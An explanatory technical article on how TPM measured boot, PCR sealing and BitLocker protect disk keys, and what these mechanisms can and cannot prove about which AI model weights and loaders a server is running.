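# Sealing keys to measured boot state: what BitLocker shows about attesting AI model weights and loaders

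## Background: disk encryption, trusted hardware and the parts of a served AI model

BitLocker is the disk-encryption feature of Microsoft Windows. In its most common set-up, the laptop obtains its own disk key at start-up, with no extra step for the user. A thief who takes the laptop therefore also takes everything needed to unlock the disk. To keep the disk locked if Windows has been altered or the thief starts another operating system from a USB stick, BitLocker relies on a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which releases the key only if the recorded start-up sequence matches an expected one.

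A related question is how a customer, an auditor or the company that trained an AI model can know that a server loaded the intended weights. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learned in training. They make up most of the model behind a chat assistant, and the server reads them from storage before it can answer anything. The text a customer gets back is poor evidence of which weights produced it. Much of the relevant hardware and cryptography is the same as in BitLocker's case, but BitLocker's check covers the programs that start the machine, while a model's behaviour depends mostly on a file that those programs read later.

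BitLocker shipped in November 2006 in the Enterprise and Ultimate editions of Windows Vista. It was designed for one narrow problem, which Ferguson (2006), in *AES-CBC + Elephant diffuser*, called "the lost laptop". Microsoft estimated that 1 to 2 percent of laptops were typically lost each year, or several a day for an organisation with 100,000 of them. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs*, Windows 11 turns BitLocker on automatically on machines that meet certain hardware requirements.

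### Hashes, signatures and wrapped keys

A cryptographic hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, the hash. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is a single byte or many gigabytes, and IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result. NIST's *hash function*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file and lists the properties that make it trustworthy. If H(x) is the hash of a file x, nobody given x can feasibly find a different file y with H(y) = H(x); for SHA-256, a blind search would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. It is also infeasible to find any pair of different files with the same hash, although a blind search for such a pair needs only around 2¹²⁸ attempts. This second property, collision resistance,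 matters when the adversary writes both files, as when a provider submits one model for audit and means to serve another.

A hash mismatch shows that two files differ, but not by how much. A model with one flipped bit among trillions fails the comparison in the same way as a model that someone has retrained to sabotage code.

A hash is also useless without the right value to compare it with, and a digital signature helps with that. The publisher hashes the file and transforms the hash with a private key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, signatures protect integrity and authenticity, but not confidentiality. A valid signature on a weights file therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. It does not show whether the signer still stands by the file or whether any particular server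 has loaded it.

Key wrapping means encrypting one key with another. NIST's *Key wrapping* entry requires the method to protect the inner key's integrity as well as its secrecy, and it applies the term only to symmetric keys, where the same key encrypts and decrypts. Other writers use the term more loosely. The extra layer mainly saves work, because an owner whose outer key leaks or has to change can re-encrypt a few dozen bytes instead of all the data. BitLocker has such a layer because, as Microsoft (2007) explained, decrypting and re-encrypting a whole disk would take a lot of work. The same arrangement suits AI weights, which can be larger than a laptop's disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and an AI developer, says that one key commonly encrypts the weights and a key management system holds a second key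 that unwraps the first.

### The TPM and the trusted execution environment

A TPM is a small processor that holds keys and a record of how the computer started. It may be a separate chip on the motherboard, part of another chip, or firmware running in a protected mode of the main processor. Software can ask a TPM to use a key without receiving a copy of it. The record consists of measurements, which are hashes of each program or setting taken before the computer uses it. The TPM keeps them in registers that software can add to but cannot set to a chosen value. Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* describes TPMs as passive, meaning that they receive commands and return responses. A TPM can withhold a key from an altered operating system, but it does not stop that system from starting.

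A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Programs can run inside a TEE but not inside a TPM. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a TEE as an environment that assures that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter the running code. Outsiders include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the hardware. The group's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists the ability to prove these protections to another party as a separate property. TEEs often have this property, but the group's definition of confidential computing requires it. The same document contrasts a TEE with a typical TPM, which protects keys but cannot guarantee that the data presented to it is correct.

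A confidential VM is a TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, cannot read the confidential VM's memory. Existing AI serving software can run inside a confidential VM with few changes. However, the protected region then includes an entire operating system, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a leaner TEE would give attackers less to exploit. Most of a large model's computation happens on accelerators, such as graphics processors, which are physically separate from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them too. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE features.

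### The parts of a served model

Serving a model means running it to answer requests, which requires much more than the weights. The table lists the usual parts of a served language model, with rough sizes.

| Part | What it does | Code or data | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the parameters learned in training | Data | About 16 GB for a small model, up to several terabytes for the largest |
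| Configuration | Gives the number and shape of the layers, the number format and default settings | Data | Kilobytes |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered fragments that the model takes as input, and back again | Mostly data: a vocabulary table | A few to tens of megabytes |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages in the format used in training | Data, though the server often executes it | Kilobytes |
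| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a task | Data | Tens of megabytes to a few gigabytes |
| Model loader | Reads the weights and places them in accelerator memory | Code | Megabytes; often part of the inference server |
| Inference server | Receives requests and runs the model on them | Code | Several gigabytes or more, with its libraries |
| Drivers | Let the operating system control the accelerators | Code | Hundreds of megabytes |
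| Operating system | Runs everything above | Code | Hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes |

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 400 billion parameters take 800 gigabytes and two trillion take four terabytes. Storing each parameter in four bits cuts these sizes to a quarter and also changes the hash, because the file's contents differ.

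However, a component's size is a poor guide to its effect on the model's behavior. A chat template of a few kilobytes can insert an instruction into every conversation, and an adapter with under one percent of the model's parameters can change how the model answers whole classes of questions. A check that covers only the main weights would miss changes to either.

The line between code and data is also less clear than the table suggests. Many chat templates are short programs in a templating language. A configuration file can select which code the server runs, some published models come with their own Python files, and some older weight formats can carry executable instructions. Still, the broad division holds, and it matters because the usual practice is to measure code. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program inside the TEE is a loader that contains nothing specific to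 any model, so it can serve many models and rarely needs to change. A measurement of the program is therefore identical for every model it can load.

### Secrecy, integrity and proof of integrity

Discussions of protected AI servers tend to run together three aims that can come apart:

- Secrecy of the weights: nobody without permission can read them.
- Integrity of the weights: they are the ones the owner intended, bit for bit.
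- Proof of integrity: someone other than the operator can verify that the server is using those weights.

An openly published model needs no secrecy, but its users still have reason to care whether a server runs an altered copy. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee integrity, as BitLocker shows. Ferguson considered an attacker who cannot read an encrypted disk but changes some of the encrypted bytes, hoping to weaken Windows when it next starts. The standard defence is a message authentication code, a short keyed check value stored with each block of data. BitLocker doesn't use these codes because disks store data in fixed-size sectors with no spare room, and keeping the codes elsewhere would slow down writing and put neighbouring data at risk in a power failure. The designers settled for what Ferguson called "poor-man's authentication", a cipher that turned any change to a sector into random garbage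 across the whole sector, which was more likely to crash the machine than to help the attacker. Microsoft has since changed the cipher. Automatic device encryption now defaults to XTS-AES, according to Microsoft's *BitLocker overview*, and that mode doesn't store authentication codes either.

Random garbage protects weights less well than it protects programs, because a model with a few hundred scrambled parameters among billions may keep producing fluent text, while a program with a scrambled sector will often crash. The obstacle that Ferguson faced hardly applies to weights, since a server writes the weight file once and then only reads it, which leaves ample room to store check values next to it.

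Checking the integrity of the weights does not prove it to someone else. An operator who hashes the weights before every load and compares the result with a known value has good evidence that nobody has tampered with them. A customer has only the operator's word, because a dishonest operator could send the expected hash while running something else. The publisher's signature on the weights file lets a third party verify where the file came from and that it is intact, a service NIST's glossary describes under *non-repudiation*, but it does not show the customer the state of the remote machine.

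A TEE gets closer, but it protects the integrity of data only while the data is in use inside it. If the operator loads the wrong weights at the start, the TEE will protect those wrong weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic focus on secrecy, and they describe the threats in confidential computing as threats to the integrity of code and the confidentiality of data. Weights are data, so a customer who needs to be sure of getting the right ones has to ask for more than protection against those threats.

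BitLocker aims to keep the disk's contents secret, and it releases the key only if the start-up programs pass an integrity check. It does not prove anything to anyone outside the laptop, and protecting the data on a lost laptop does not require such proof.

### Who the adversary is

BitLocker is designed to protect a laptop's owner from a thief who has the laptop but doesn't know its password, and it trusts the owner's Windows installation. Without encryption, the thief could move the drive to another computer, or start a different operating system and reset the administrator's password. Ferguson estimated that anyone with an internet connection could get the tools for the second attack in half an hour. Microsoft openly said that the TPM-only mode does not cover insiders who can log on, attacks on Windows once it is running, or hardware attacks. Ferguson defended leaving out hardware attacks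 because far fewer people can carry one out than can run a script.

The possible attackers of an AI server include the company that operates it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the model owner, the data owner who sends the questions, and the service provider whose machines do the work, and they ask each party to treat the other two as possible adversaries. They also assume that an attacker has complete control over the network, the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and every machine outside the TEE. This attacker could be a malicious host operator, or an intruder who has broken into the operator's systems and may want to steal the weights or change them unnoticed.

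A dishonest provider is a different problem because it does not need to break in. The provider chooses which weights go into the server, and might substitute a smaller model to save money or serve a version other than the one an auditor examined. If the provider also builds the loader, other parties can rely on the loader's measurement only if they have checked what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say of their own design that when one party builds the program alone, the others cannot be sure it contains nothing extra.

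A host operator also has much more physical access than a laptop thief, who gets one machine, while the operator has thousands of servers and years of undisturbed time with them. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should resist basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the connections between chips, but it excludes long, invasive attacks on the processor itself. Its stated goal is to make attacks not "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that states may judge economic viability differently. The documents on a stolen laptop will seldom be worth a long, invasive attack, but the weights of a leading AI model might be.

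## How a TPM records what a computer booted

A TPM cannot inspect the programs that run on the main processor. Its record of a start-up consists of hashes that those programs send it. A malicious program would find it hard to falsify this record because each start-up program hashes the next one before running it, and software can add to the TPM's registers but cannot set them to a chosen value.

### The extend operation

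The registers that hold the record are Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs. A typical TPM has 24 of them, numbered from 0. When the computer resets, PCRs 0 to 15 return to a fixed starting value, normally all zeros. After that, software can change them only through an operation named extend. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide from an open-source project whose code underlies much PC firmware, gives the formula, which in the notation used here is:

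new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean joining the values end to end. With SHA-256, the old PCR value and the measurement are 32 bytes each. The TPM hashes the combined 64 bytes and stores the 32-byte result in the PCR, so the PCR stays the same size however many measurements go into it.

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standards, sets out the rules for PCs in its *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023). The specification recommends that the main processor do most of the hashing, because the TPM is usually a slow chip on a slow connection. The TPM then receives only the finished hash, even for a file of several terabytes.

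A toy example shows how extending works. Suppose the PCR starts at 0 and each step applies the rule new = (7 × old + digest) mod 101, where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. This rule provides no security. If the firmware, boot manager and OS loader have the digests 12, 30 and 45, the first step gives 7 × 0 + 12 = 12. The second gives 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves 13, and the third gives 7 × 13 + 45 = 136, which leaves 35.

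| Digests, in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 30, 45 (the expected start-up) | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| 12, 31, 45 (altered boot manager) | 12 | 14 | 42 |
| 12, 45, 30 (last two swapped) | 12 | 28 | 24 |

Changing one digest by 1 changes the final value, and so does recording the same three digests in a different order. Order matters because each step multiplies the previous result. In a real PCR, each step hashes the previous result instead, so order matters there too.

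The toy rule is insecure because anyone can calculate which digest will produce a chosen value. If an altered boot manager has brought the register to 14, a final digest of 38 instead of 45 would bring it to 35, the value an unaltered boot produces. Extending 35 with a digest of 71 would then return the register to 13, erasing the last entry. With SHA-256, an attacker could find a measurement that moves a PCR to a chosen value only by blind search, which is infeasible. The TPM has no command for removing an entry from these PCRs, so the only way to get rid of one is to restart the computer, which begins the whole sequence again from the first code.

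If malicious software could reset the TPM alone, it could clear the PCRs while the computer was running and then extend them with the measurements of a clean start-up. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires the TPM and the main processor to reset together.

The sensitivity to order also constrains firmware makers. The profile allows them some choice about the order of measurements but requires them to use the same order at every start-up. Otherwise a computer could fail to obtain its disk key even though nobody had changed anything.

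### From power-on to the operating system

The profile's main rule is that a program must measure any code before handing control to it. On a Windows PC, the sequence is roughly as follows.

1. The processor and the TPM reset, and the processor begins at a fixed piece of code, the static root of trust. This code starts the TPM and extends PCR 0 with its own version identifier. It then hashes the next part of the firmware, extends PCR 0 with the result, and runs that part.
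2. The firmware sets up the hardware. It hashes any drivers that it finds on add-in cards before it starts them, and it records security settings that affect the start-up.
3. The firmware picks a device to start from, usually the internal disk. It hashes the boot manager that it finds there, extends PCR 4, and runs the boot manager.
4. The boot manager hashes the OS loader, extends a PCR, and runs the loader, which starts the operating system.

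Nothing earlier in the boot sequence verifies the static root of trust. The profile requires that it be changeable only by means the manufacturer controls, and bases trust in every later measurement on this component's integrity.

The profile's requirements also weaken as the sequence goes on. The profile requires firmware to measure the boot manager, but only recommends that the boot manager measure what it runs next. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a boot manager that skips this step breaks the chain, but it places no requirements on operating systems. The operating system's developers decide how far the measurements continue after that. The profile's rules therefore don't cover a weights file that an AI server reads once the operating system is running.

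The chain is "static" because it can begin only when the machine resets. A dynamic root of trust starts a separate chain while the computer is running. The processor resets PCR 17 and measures a small program into it, so trust in that program does not have to depend on the firmware that ran earlier.

These rules come from version 1.06 of the profile, dated December 2023, which the Trusted Computing Group still lists as the latest. The group has since revised two companion documents, neither of which replaces the rules about what firmware measures. The *TPM 2.0 Library*, which defines the TPM's commands, reached version 185 in March 2026. Version 1.07 of the *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*, which covers the chip itself, adds cryptography meant to resist quantum computers.

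### What each PCR holds

One PCR would be enough to detect a change anywhere in the boot sequence. TPMs have several so that owners can choose which changes will lock them out of a sealed secret. To seal a secret, a TPM encrypts it so that it can be decrypted only by that TPM and only under chosen conditions, such as particular PCR values. The Trusted Computing Group assigns similar components to the same PCR, so an owner can seal a secret to the boot manager, for instance, without also tying it to every add-in card.

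TianoCore's memory aid for the first six PCRs is that even-numbered ones hold code and odd-numbered ones hold configuration, with 0 and 1 for the computer's manufacturer, 2 and 3 for third parties, and 4 and 5 for starting the operating system. The table lists the six PCRs that matter most for BitLocker and for the comparison with AI servers.

| PCR | What goes into it | Ordinary events that change it |
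|---|---|---|
| 0 | The static root's version, the manufacturer's firmware and its built-in drivers | A firmware update |
| 2 | Drivers and programs from add-in cards and other third parties | Adding or updating a card, and sometimes moving it to another slot |
| 4 | The boot manager's code and the attempts to boot | A boot manager update, or starting from a different device |
| 5 | The boot manager's configuration and the disk's partition table | Repartitioning the disk |
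| 7 | The Secure Boot setting, its keys and lists, and the list entries that approved the programs | Turning Secure Boot off, or updating its lists |
| 11 | Whatever the operating system chooses, since the profile leaves PCRs 8 to 15 to it; Windows uses this one for BitLocker | Depends on the operating system |

BitLocker does not check all of these in every set-up, and its choice among them determines which changes lock the disk.

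An honest owner might do anything listed in the right-hand column, so a changed PCR isn't by itself evidence of an attack. Much of the profile is meant to prevent PCR changes that have no bearing on security. Firmware must leave out clocks and other values that update themselves. It must hash a program before adjusting it to its place in memory, because the adjusted copy could differ between start-ups. It also leaves out serial numbers, so that a fleet of identical laptops can share one set of expected values.

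Older rules required firmware to record each device it tried to start from, so a disc left in the drive could change PCR 4 even if the computer ran no code from it. The Trusted Computing Group later let manufacturers turn those entries off. Until version 1.06 of the rules, the measured copy of the partition table included identifiers unique to each disk, which made PCR 5 difficult to check against a shared value. Firmware now replaces those identifiers with zeros before hashing.

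### The event log

A PCR value is 32 bytes that look random. It can confirm a guess about what a computer ran, but nobody can work backwards from it to a list of programs. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log. The profile requires the firmware to extend the PCR and write the log entry as a single operation. Each entry contains the PCR number, the event type, the digest, and descriptive data such as where the program came from.

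The log sits in ordinary memory, where malicious software can edit it, but anyone who also has reliable PCR values can test it. The checker starts from the PCR's starting value, applies the extend formula to the logged digests in order, and compares the result with the real PCR value. In the toy example, replaying a log that lists 12, 30 and 45 gives 35. If the TPM holds 42, the log does not match what the programs sent to the TPM. The checker then cannot rely on the log, and cannot tell from the mismatch alone which entry is wrong.

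A log that passes this test is much more useful than the PCR value alone, because the checker can look at each entry separately. Manufacturers can publish a signed list of the digests they expect, which the Trusted Computing Group calls a reference integrity manifest. TianoCore describes how a checker might interpret partial matches. If the manufacturer's code in PCR 0 and the Secure Boot policy match but the configuration in PCR 1 does not, someone has probably changed a firmware setting. If the policy matches but the code does not, someone has updated or replaced the firmware.

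Replaying the log tests its digests more thoroughly than its descriptions. For some settings, the digest is the hash of the logged data, so a checker can recompute it. For a program, the digest is the hash of the program file, so someone could change the program's logged location without affecting the replay. Version 1.06 provides an option to also record a hash of the whole log in the TPM, which helps detect such edits.

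The operating system may copy the log shortly before the firmware finishes measuring. Replaying that copy would then fail even on a machine that nobody had tampered with, so the firmware also writes any later entries to a second table.

To unseal a secret, the TPM compares the current PCR values with those in the policy and releases the secret only if they match. It doesn't use the log. This keeps the decision simple but gives the owner no explanation. The log helps mainly when a person or another computer has to check the machine from outside, and they also need the PCR values in a report signed by the TPM.

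### Separators

Before the firmware first tries to start an operating system, it extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a separator, a fixed, publicly known value that carries no information about any program. In PCRs 0 to 3, the separator marks the end of the firmware's measurements, so someone reading the log can tell the firmware's entries from those of software that ran later. In PCR 4, the boot manager's measurement comes after the separator.

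Separators also let firmware keep secrets from the operating system. In the toy example, suppose the firmware's measurements end at 35 and the separator has a digest of 1. The PCR moves to 7 × 35 + 1 = 246, which leaves 44. The firmware can open a secret sealed to 35 only before it adds the separator. In the toy example, later software could return the PCR to 35 with a digest of 30. With a real hash, nothing that runs after the separator can feasibly restore the earlier value, so the secret stays sealed until the next start-up. BitLocker uses PCR 11 on the same principle.

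When the firmware cannot take a required measurement, it must extend all eight PCRs with a different separator value, which marks an error. A secret sealed to a normal start-up will then not open.

### Measured boot and Secure Boot

The process described so far is measured boot, which only records what the computer boots. If a thief starts a laptop from a USB stick, the firmware hashes the unfamiliar boot manager, extends PCR 4 with the hash, and runs the boot manager. The changed PCR 4 can keep the disk key locked, but the thief's operating system still starts.

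Secure Boot blocks drivers and boot managers that fail a check by the firmware. The firmware holds a list of permitted signers and program hashes and another of forbidden ones, and it checks each program against both lists before running it. Secure Boot doesn't need a TPM, and it keeps no history that another party could examine.

Secure Boot and measured boot cannot replace each other. Secure Boot accepts any program with a permitted signature, which can include operating systems other than the one the owner installed, and someone with access to the firmware settings may be able to turn it off. Measured boot distinguishes between permitted programs because their hashes differ, but it does not stop a forbidden one from running.

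The firmware measures into PCR 7 whether Secure Boot is on, the keys and lists that make up its policy, and the entry on the permitted list that approved each program. If one signer's entry approved several programs, the firmware measures that entry only once. PCR 7 can therefore stay the same when a vendor replaces a boot manager with a new version from the same signer. This makes updates easier, but it means PCR 7 may not show which version ran. If someone enables a firmware debugger, the firmware must record that in PCR 7 too, because a debugger could interfere with Secure Boot's checks. The firmware doesn't need to measure programs that Secure Boot rejects, because they never run.

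### Why an altered program shows up

The case for believing a set of PCR values rests on four premises:

1. The first code to run is genuine and correctly measures the next program.
2. Every genuine program in the sequence measures the next one before running it, and stays under its author's control while it does so.
3. Software cannot undo an extend, or reset the PCRs without restarting the whole computer.
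4. Nobody can find a different program with the same hash as the expected one, or a measurement that would bring an altered PCR back to its expected value.

Suppose all four hold and someone has altered one or more programs in the sequence. Every program before the earliest altered one was genuine, so a genuine program hashed the altered file and extended a PCR with the result before the altered program ran. The altered program can then send the TPM any values, including the correct hashes of the programs that should have followed, but it can't remove its own hash from the PCR, so the final value will be wrong.

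A program can falsify the record of what comes after it but not its own entry, because the program before it took that measurement. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a computer that tries to boot from one device, fails, and then boots from another. The log will show both attempts, and the group warns checkers in its profile not to ignore the failed one. Malicious code that ran from the first device could have added entries that made it look as if it had failed to run and the computer had moved on. The code's own hash would still be in PCR 4, ahead of the false entries.

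The argument is a good one as far as it goes, and its weak points are in the premises.

If the expected boot manager has a bug, an attacker may be able to take it over while it is running, after its correct hash has been recorded in the PCR. The attacker can then run a different OS loader while sending the TPM the hash of the expected one. Every PCR will match, but the record will be false from that point on. The earlier the takeover happens, the more of the record the attacker controls. Preventing this requires fixing the bug and no longer accepting the old version, which measured boot does not do automatically.

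If the firmware leaves PCRs unused, a later program could fill them with the measurements of a clean start-up. Several of the profile's rules guard against this. Some TPMs keep parallel sets of PCRs for different hash functions, and firmware must extend every set that is in use. If the owner has hidden the TPM from the operating system, the firmware must still extend the separators. If the first code cannot start the TPM, it must keep later software from starting it and supplying false measurements, even if that means shutting the computer down.

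The premise about the first code matters most, because an attacker who changes that code can falsify the whole record. The altered code can send the TPM the measurements of the original code, including its version identifier, and then run anything. The profile allows the first code to measure itself, but this doesn't help if an attacker has replaced that code.

In *BIOS Chronomancy*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit, examined the first-stage measuring code of a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop and found that it did not meet the specification's requirements. They showed that a 51-byte change to this code could make it replay the expected measurements. They proposed adding a self-check that would take longer to run if an attacker tampered with it, so that an outside computer could notice the delay.

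The Trusted Computing Group (2013) replied that its specifications had always required a secure process for updating the first code, and that the laptop's design predated the US government's 2011 guidance on the subject. This seems a fair defence of the specification, but it is less reassuring for someone judging a particular computer, because PCR values do not show whether the manufacturer followed the rules. A laptop with badly protected first code produces the same values as it would if that code were well protected, until an attacker exploits the weakness, and possibly afterwards too.

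Newer machines can move the starting point out of the rewritable firmware. With Intel's Boot Guard, for example, the processor runs a small module signed by Intel before any of the computer maker's firmware. As TianoCore explains, the module can measure the first block of firmware into the TPM, or check it against a hash that the computer maker has approved. Rewriting the firmware chip would then change PCR 0 or cause the check to fail. The module, the processor that runs it, and the signing keys behind them still have to be trustworthy, since no earlier component measures them.

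## How BitLocker releases a disk key only to the expected boot state

BitLocker uses the measured-boot record to control access to the disk key. If a computer's PCRs hold the wrong values, it cannot get the key from its TPM, and the owner has to unlock the disk some other way.

### The key chain

BitLocker uses two keys between the TPM and the data. The full volume encryption key, a 128-bit or 256-bit AES key, encrypts the disk's sectors. The volume master key encrypts the full volume encryption key. BitLocker encrypts the volume master key once for each way of unlocking the disk, which Microsoft calls a key protector.

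| Key or secret | What it unlocks | Where it is while the computer is off |
|---|---|---|
| Full volume encryption key | The disk's sectors | On the disk, encrypted under the volume master key |
| Volume master key | The full volume encryption key | On the disk, in one encrypted copy for each protector |
| The TPM's own storage key | The TPM protector's copy of the master key | In the TPM |
| Recovery password | Another copy of the master key | Away from the computer, for instance in the owner's Microsoft account or on paper |

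*A Deep Dive into TPM-based BitLocker Drive Encryption*, an analysis by the Swiss security firm SCRT, explains that BitLocker's keys are in blocks of metadata on the encrypted disk, although many people believe that the TPM stores them. BitLocker keeps three copies of this metadata in case part of the disk fails. On the machine that SCRT examined, the metadata held two encrypted copies of the master key, one for the TPM and one for the recovery password. The example volume in Microsoft's *BitLocker operations guide* has the same two protectors.

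A thief who removes the disk gets every encrypted key on it, but can't decrypt the TPM's copy without the original TPM, which is still in the computer. If the TPM breaks, the owner can still recover the data with the recovery password, which decrypts a different copy.

An owner can add or remove a protector without re-encrypting the disk. But any single protector can unlock the disk, so it is only as safe as the weakest one. If the recovery password is on a note in the laptop bag, a thief can use it to unlock the disk even if the TPM policy is strict.

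While Windows runs, the key that encrypts the disk's sectors has traditionally been in ordinary memory. Recent releases of Windows 11 can use a dedicated encryption engine on processors that have one. Microsoft says the hardware then wraps the sector key, which reduces the plain key's exposure to the main processor and memory.

### Sealing the master key under a PCR policy

The TPM protector's copy of the master key is a sealed object. The data that BitLocker stores for it, as SCRT describes the layout, has four parts. Two of them, one public and one private, are the material that the TPM needs to recover the key. The third is a list of PCRs, and the fourth is a digest of the values those PCRs must hold. For a policy that covers PCRs 7 and 11, the digest is:

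expected digest = SHA-256(PCR 7 || PCR 11)

The formula uses the value each PCR should have when the boot manager asks for the key. To unseal the master key, the boot manager sends the sealed object to the TPM. The TPM hashes the current values of the listed PCRs in the same way and returns the master key only if the result satisfies the policy.

In the toy example from the previous section, the register stood at 13 after the expected boot manager and at 14 after an altered one. Suppose the policy also covers a second register, which should still be at 0, and combines the two as (7 × first + second) mod 101. The expected digest is 7 × 13 + 0 = 91. With the altered boot manager, the digest is 7 × 14 + 0 = 98, so the TPM does not release the key.

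Editing the expected digest on the disk would not help a thief. The sealed object is tied to the policy under which BitLocker created it, and the TPM checks an authentication code to detect tampering.

The TPM can seal a key to PCR values other than its current ones. Owners usually turn BitLocker on from within Windows, when PCR 11 has changed from its value early in the start-up. So BitLocker reads the current value of PCR 7, combines it with a string of zeros for PCR 11, and gives the TPM the resulting digest. SCRT confirmed this by repeating the calculation and getting a digest that matched the one stored on the disk.

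### From power-on to an unlocked disk

Some program has to run before the disk is unlocked, so that program cannot be on the encrypted part of the disk. BitLocker therefore stores the boot manager on a second, unencrypted partition. Anyone who has the laptop can change the files on that partition, so BitLocker relies on measurement to detect changes to the boot manager.

A normal start-up with the TPM as the only protector in use goes like this:

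1. The firmware takes its usual measurements, ending with the boot manager, and runs the boot manager.
2. The boot manager reads BitLocker's metadata and sends the sealed master key to the TPM.
3. The TPM finds that the PCRs match the policy and returns the master key.
4. The boot manager uses the master key to check that nobody has altered the metadata, and to decrypt the full volume encryption key.
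5. The boot manager checks the OS loader and the boot settings against requirements stored in the metadata.
6. The boot manager extends PCR 11, so that no later program can repeat the request to the TPM. It then passes control to the OS loader.
7. The OS loader starts Windows from the encrypted disk and hands it the master key. From then on, Windows decrypts sectors as it reads them.

The owner sees only the usual sign-in screen. Steps 2 to 7 follow a Vista-era account by Jamie Hunter of Microsoft. At that time, the first code on the disk was a small boot record instead of a file the firmware could find by name. Microsoft's current documentation describes the same exchange with the TPM and the same check on the recipient.

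### The same start-up with an altered boot manager

Suppose a thief replaces a laptop's boot manager with a copy that also writes the master key to a USB stick. Secure Boot is off, and BitLocker's policy includes PCR 4.

The firmware hashes the altered file, extends PCR 4 with the result and runs the file. The altered boot manager sends the sealed master key to the TPM, as the original would. PCR 4 has the wrong value, so the TPM returns an error, and the thief's program cannot decrypt the key. If the rest of its code works as before, it shows the BitLocker recovery screen and prompts for a 48-digit password.

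Secure Boot would have blocked the file, because the change would have broken Microsoft's signature. If the thief turned Secure Boot off first, a policy that includes PCR 7 would keep the key sealed.

BitLocker withholds the disk key if the boot code has been edited. This is harder to get around than an ordinary check, in which a program compares two hashes and halts if they differ. A thief who can edit the program can delete such a check, but with BitLocker the edit itself makes the key unavailable. Hunter observed that a boot manager holding the master key must be genuine, so later steps don't need to test it separately.

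This kind of enforcement works only if the attacker needs something that is locked. It does not stop the thief from erasing the disk and installing another operating system. It also could not by itself keep a server from running an altered copy of an openly published AI model, because the operator can load those weights without a key.

When the TPM withholds the key, the owner sees a recovery prompt drawn by software that may have just failed the check. Typing the recovery password into an altered boot manager gives it the master key. The prompt is therefore a reason to find out what changed before entering the password.

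### The two standard sets of PCRs

BitLocker's policy does not cover every PCR. Windows chooses between two standard sets, which Microsoft calls validation profiles.

| Profile | When Windows uses it | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| PCRs 7 and 11 | Secure Boot is on, and the firmware's record in PCR 7 has the form that BitLocker expects | The Secure Boot policy and the signer of the boot programs |
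| PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 11 | PCR 7 is unavailable or contains something unexpected | The exact firmware, add-in drivers and boot manager |

PCR 11 is in both profiles because it controls when the TPM may release the key. The other PCRs record what the computer booted, identified either by signer or by exact hash, and each approach has drawbacks.

BitLocker restricts what PCR 7 may contain. Microsoft tells computer makers that the firmware must record the parts of the Secure Boot policy in a fixed order, with nothing in between. A separator may follow. After that, BitLocker expects a single entry from the permitted list, the one for the certificate that signs Windows.

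Several ordinary things break this pattern. The firmware may load a graphics card's driver during start-up and add an entry for the driver's signer. The owner may have started a different operating system before Windows, or the firmware may be in debug mode. Microsoft's *Windows Server shows PCR7 configuration as "Binding not possible"* explains that the certificate for third-party boot software could also have signed a malicious boot loader. When BitLocker finds that signer in the record, it switches from relying on signers to relying on exact hashes.

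Microsoft says that Windows is secure with either profile. Administrators can also choose their own set of PCRs. Kapil Arya's *Configure TPM platform validation profile for native UEFI firmware configurations*, which reprints Microsoft's text for the setting, warns that adding PCRs makes BitLocker more sensitive to both malicious and authorised changes, while leaving them out makes it less sensitive. A custom set without PCR 7 also prevents BitLocker from using Secure Boot to check the boot settings.

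### PCR 11 and the short release window

The PCRs that describe the firmware and the boot manager usually keep their values after Windows has started. If the policy covered only those PCRs, a program running hours later could get the TPM to unseal the master key. BitLocker uses PCR 11 to prevent this.

BitLocker seals the master key to PCR 11's initial value of all zeros. Before the boot manager passes control to any loader, it extends PCR 11. The TPM's policy check then fails, so the key can't be unsealed until the next restart.

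In the toy example, the second register stands for PCR 11. If the boot manager extends it with a digest of 1, it changes from 0 to 7 × 0 + 1 = 1. The combined result becomes 7 × 13 + 1 = 92 instead of 91, although the register that describes the boot manager hasn't changed. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* also describes PCR 11 as changing from 0 to 1, which is a simplification because a real PCR 11 holds a hash after the boot manager extends it.

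The same document describes an attacker who replaces the laptop's disk with one that holds a different operating system, but leaves the other hardware and the firmware unchanged. The attacker has copied the sealed master key from the original disk and tries to unseal it with the laptop's own TPM. The firmware is as expected, and so is the boot manager if the attacker has installed a genuine copy. But the genuine boot manager extends PCR 11 before it starts any operating system, so by the time the attacker's system makes the request, PCR 11 no longer matches the value the key was sealed to, and the TPM refuses to release it.

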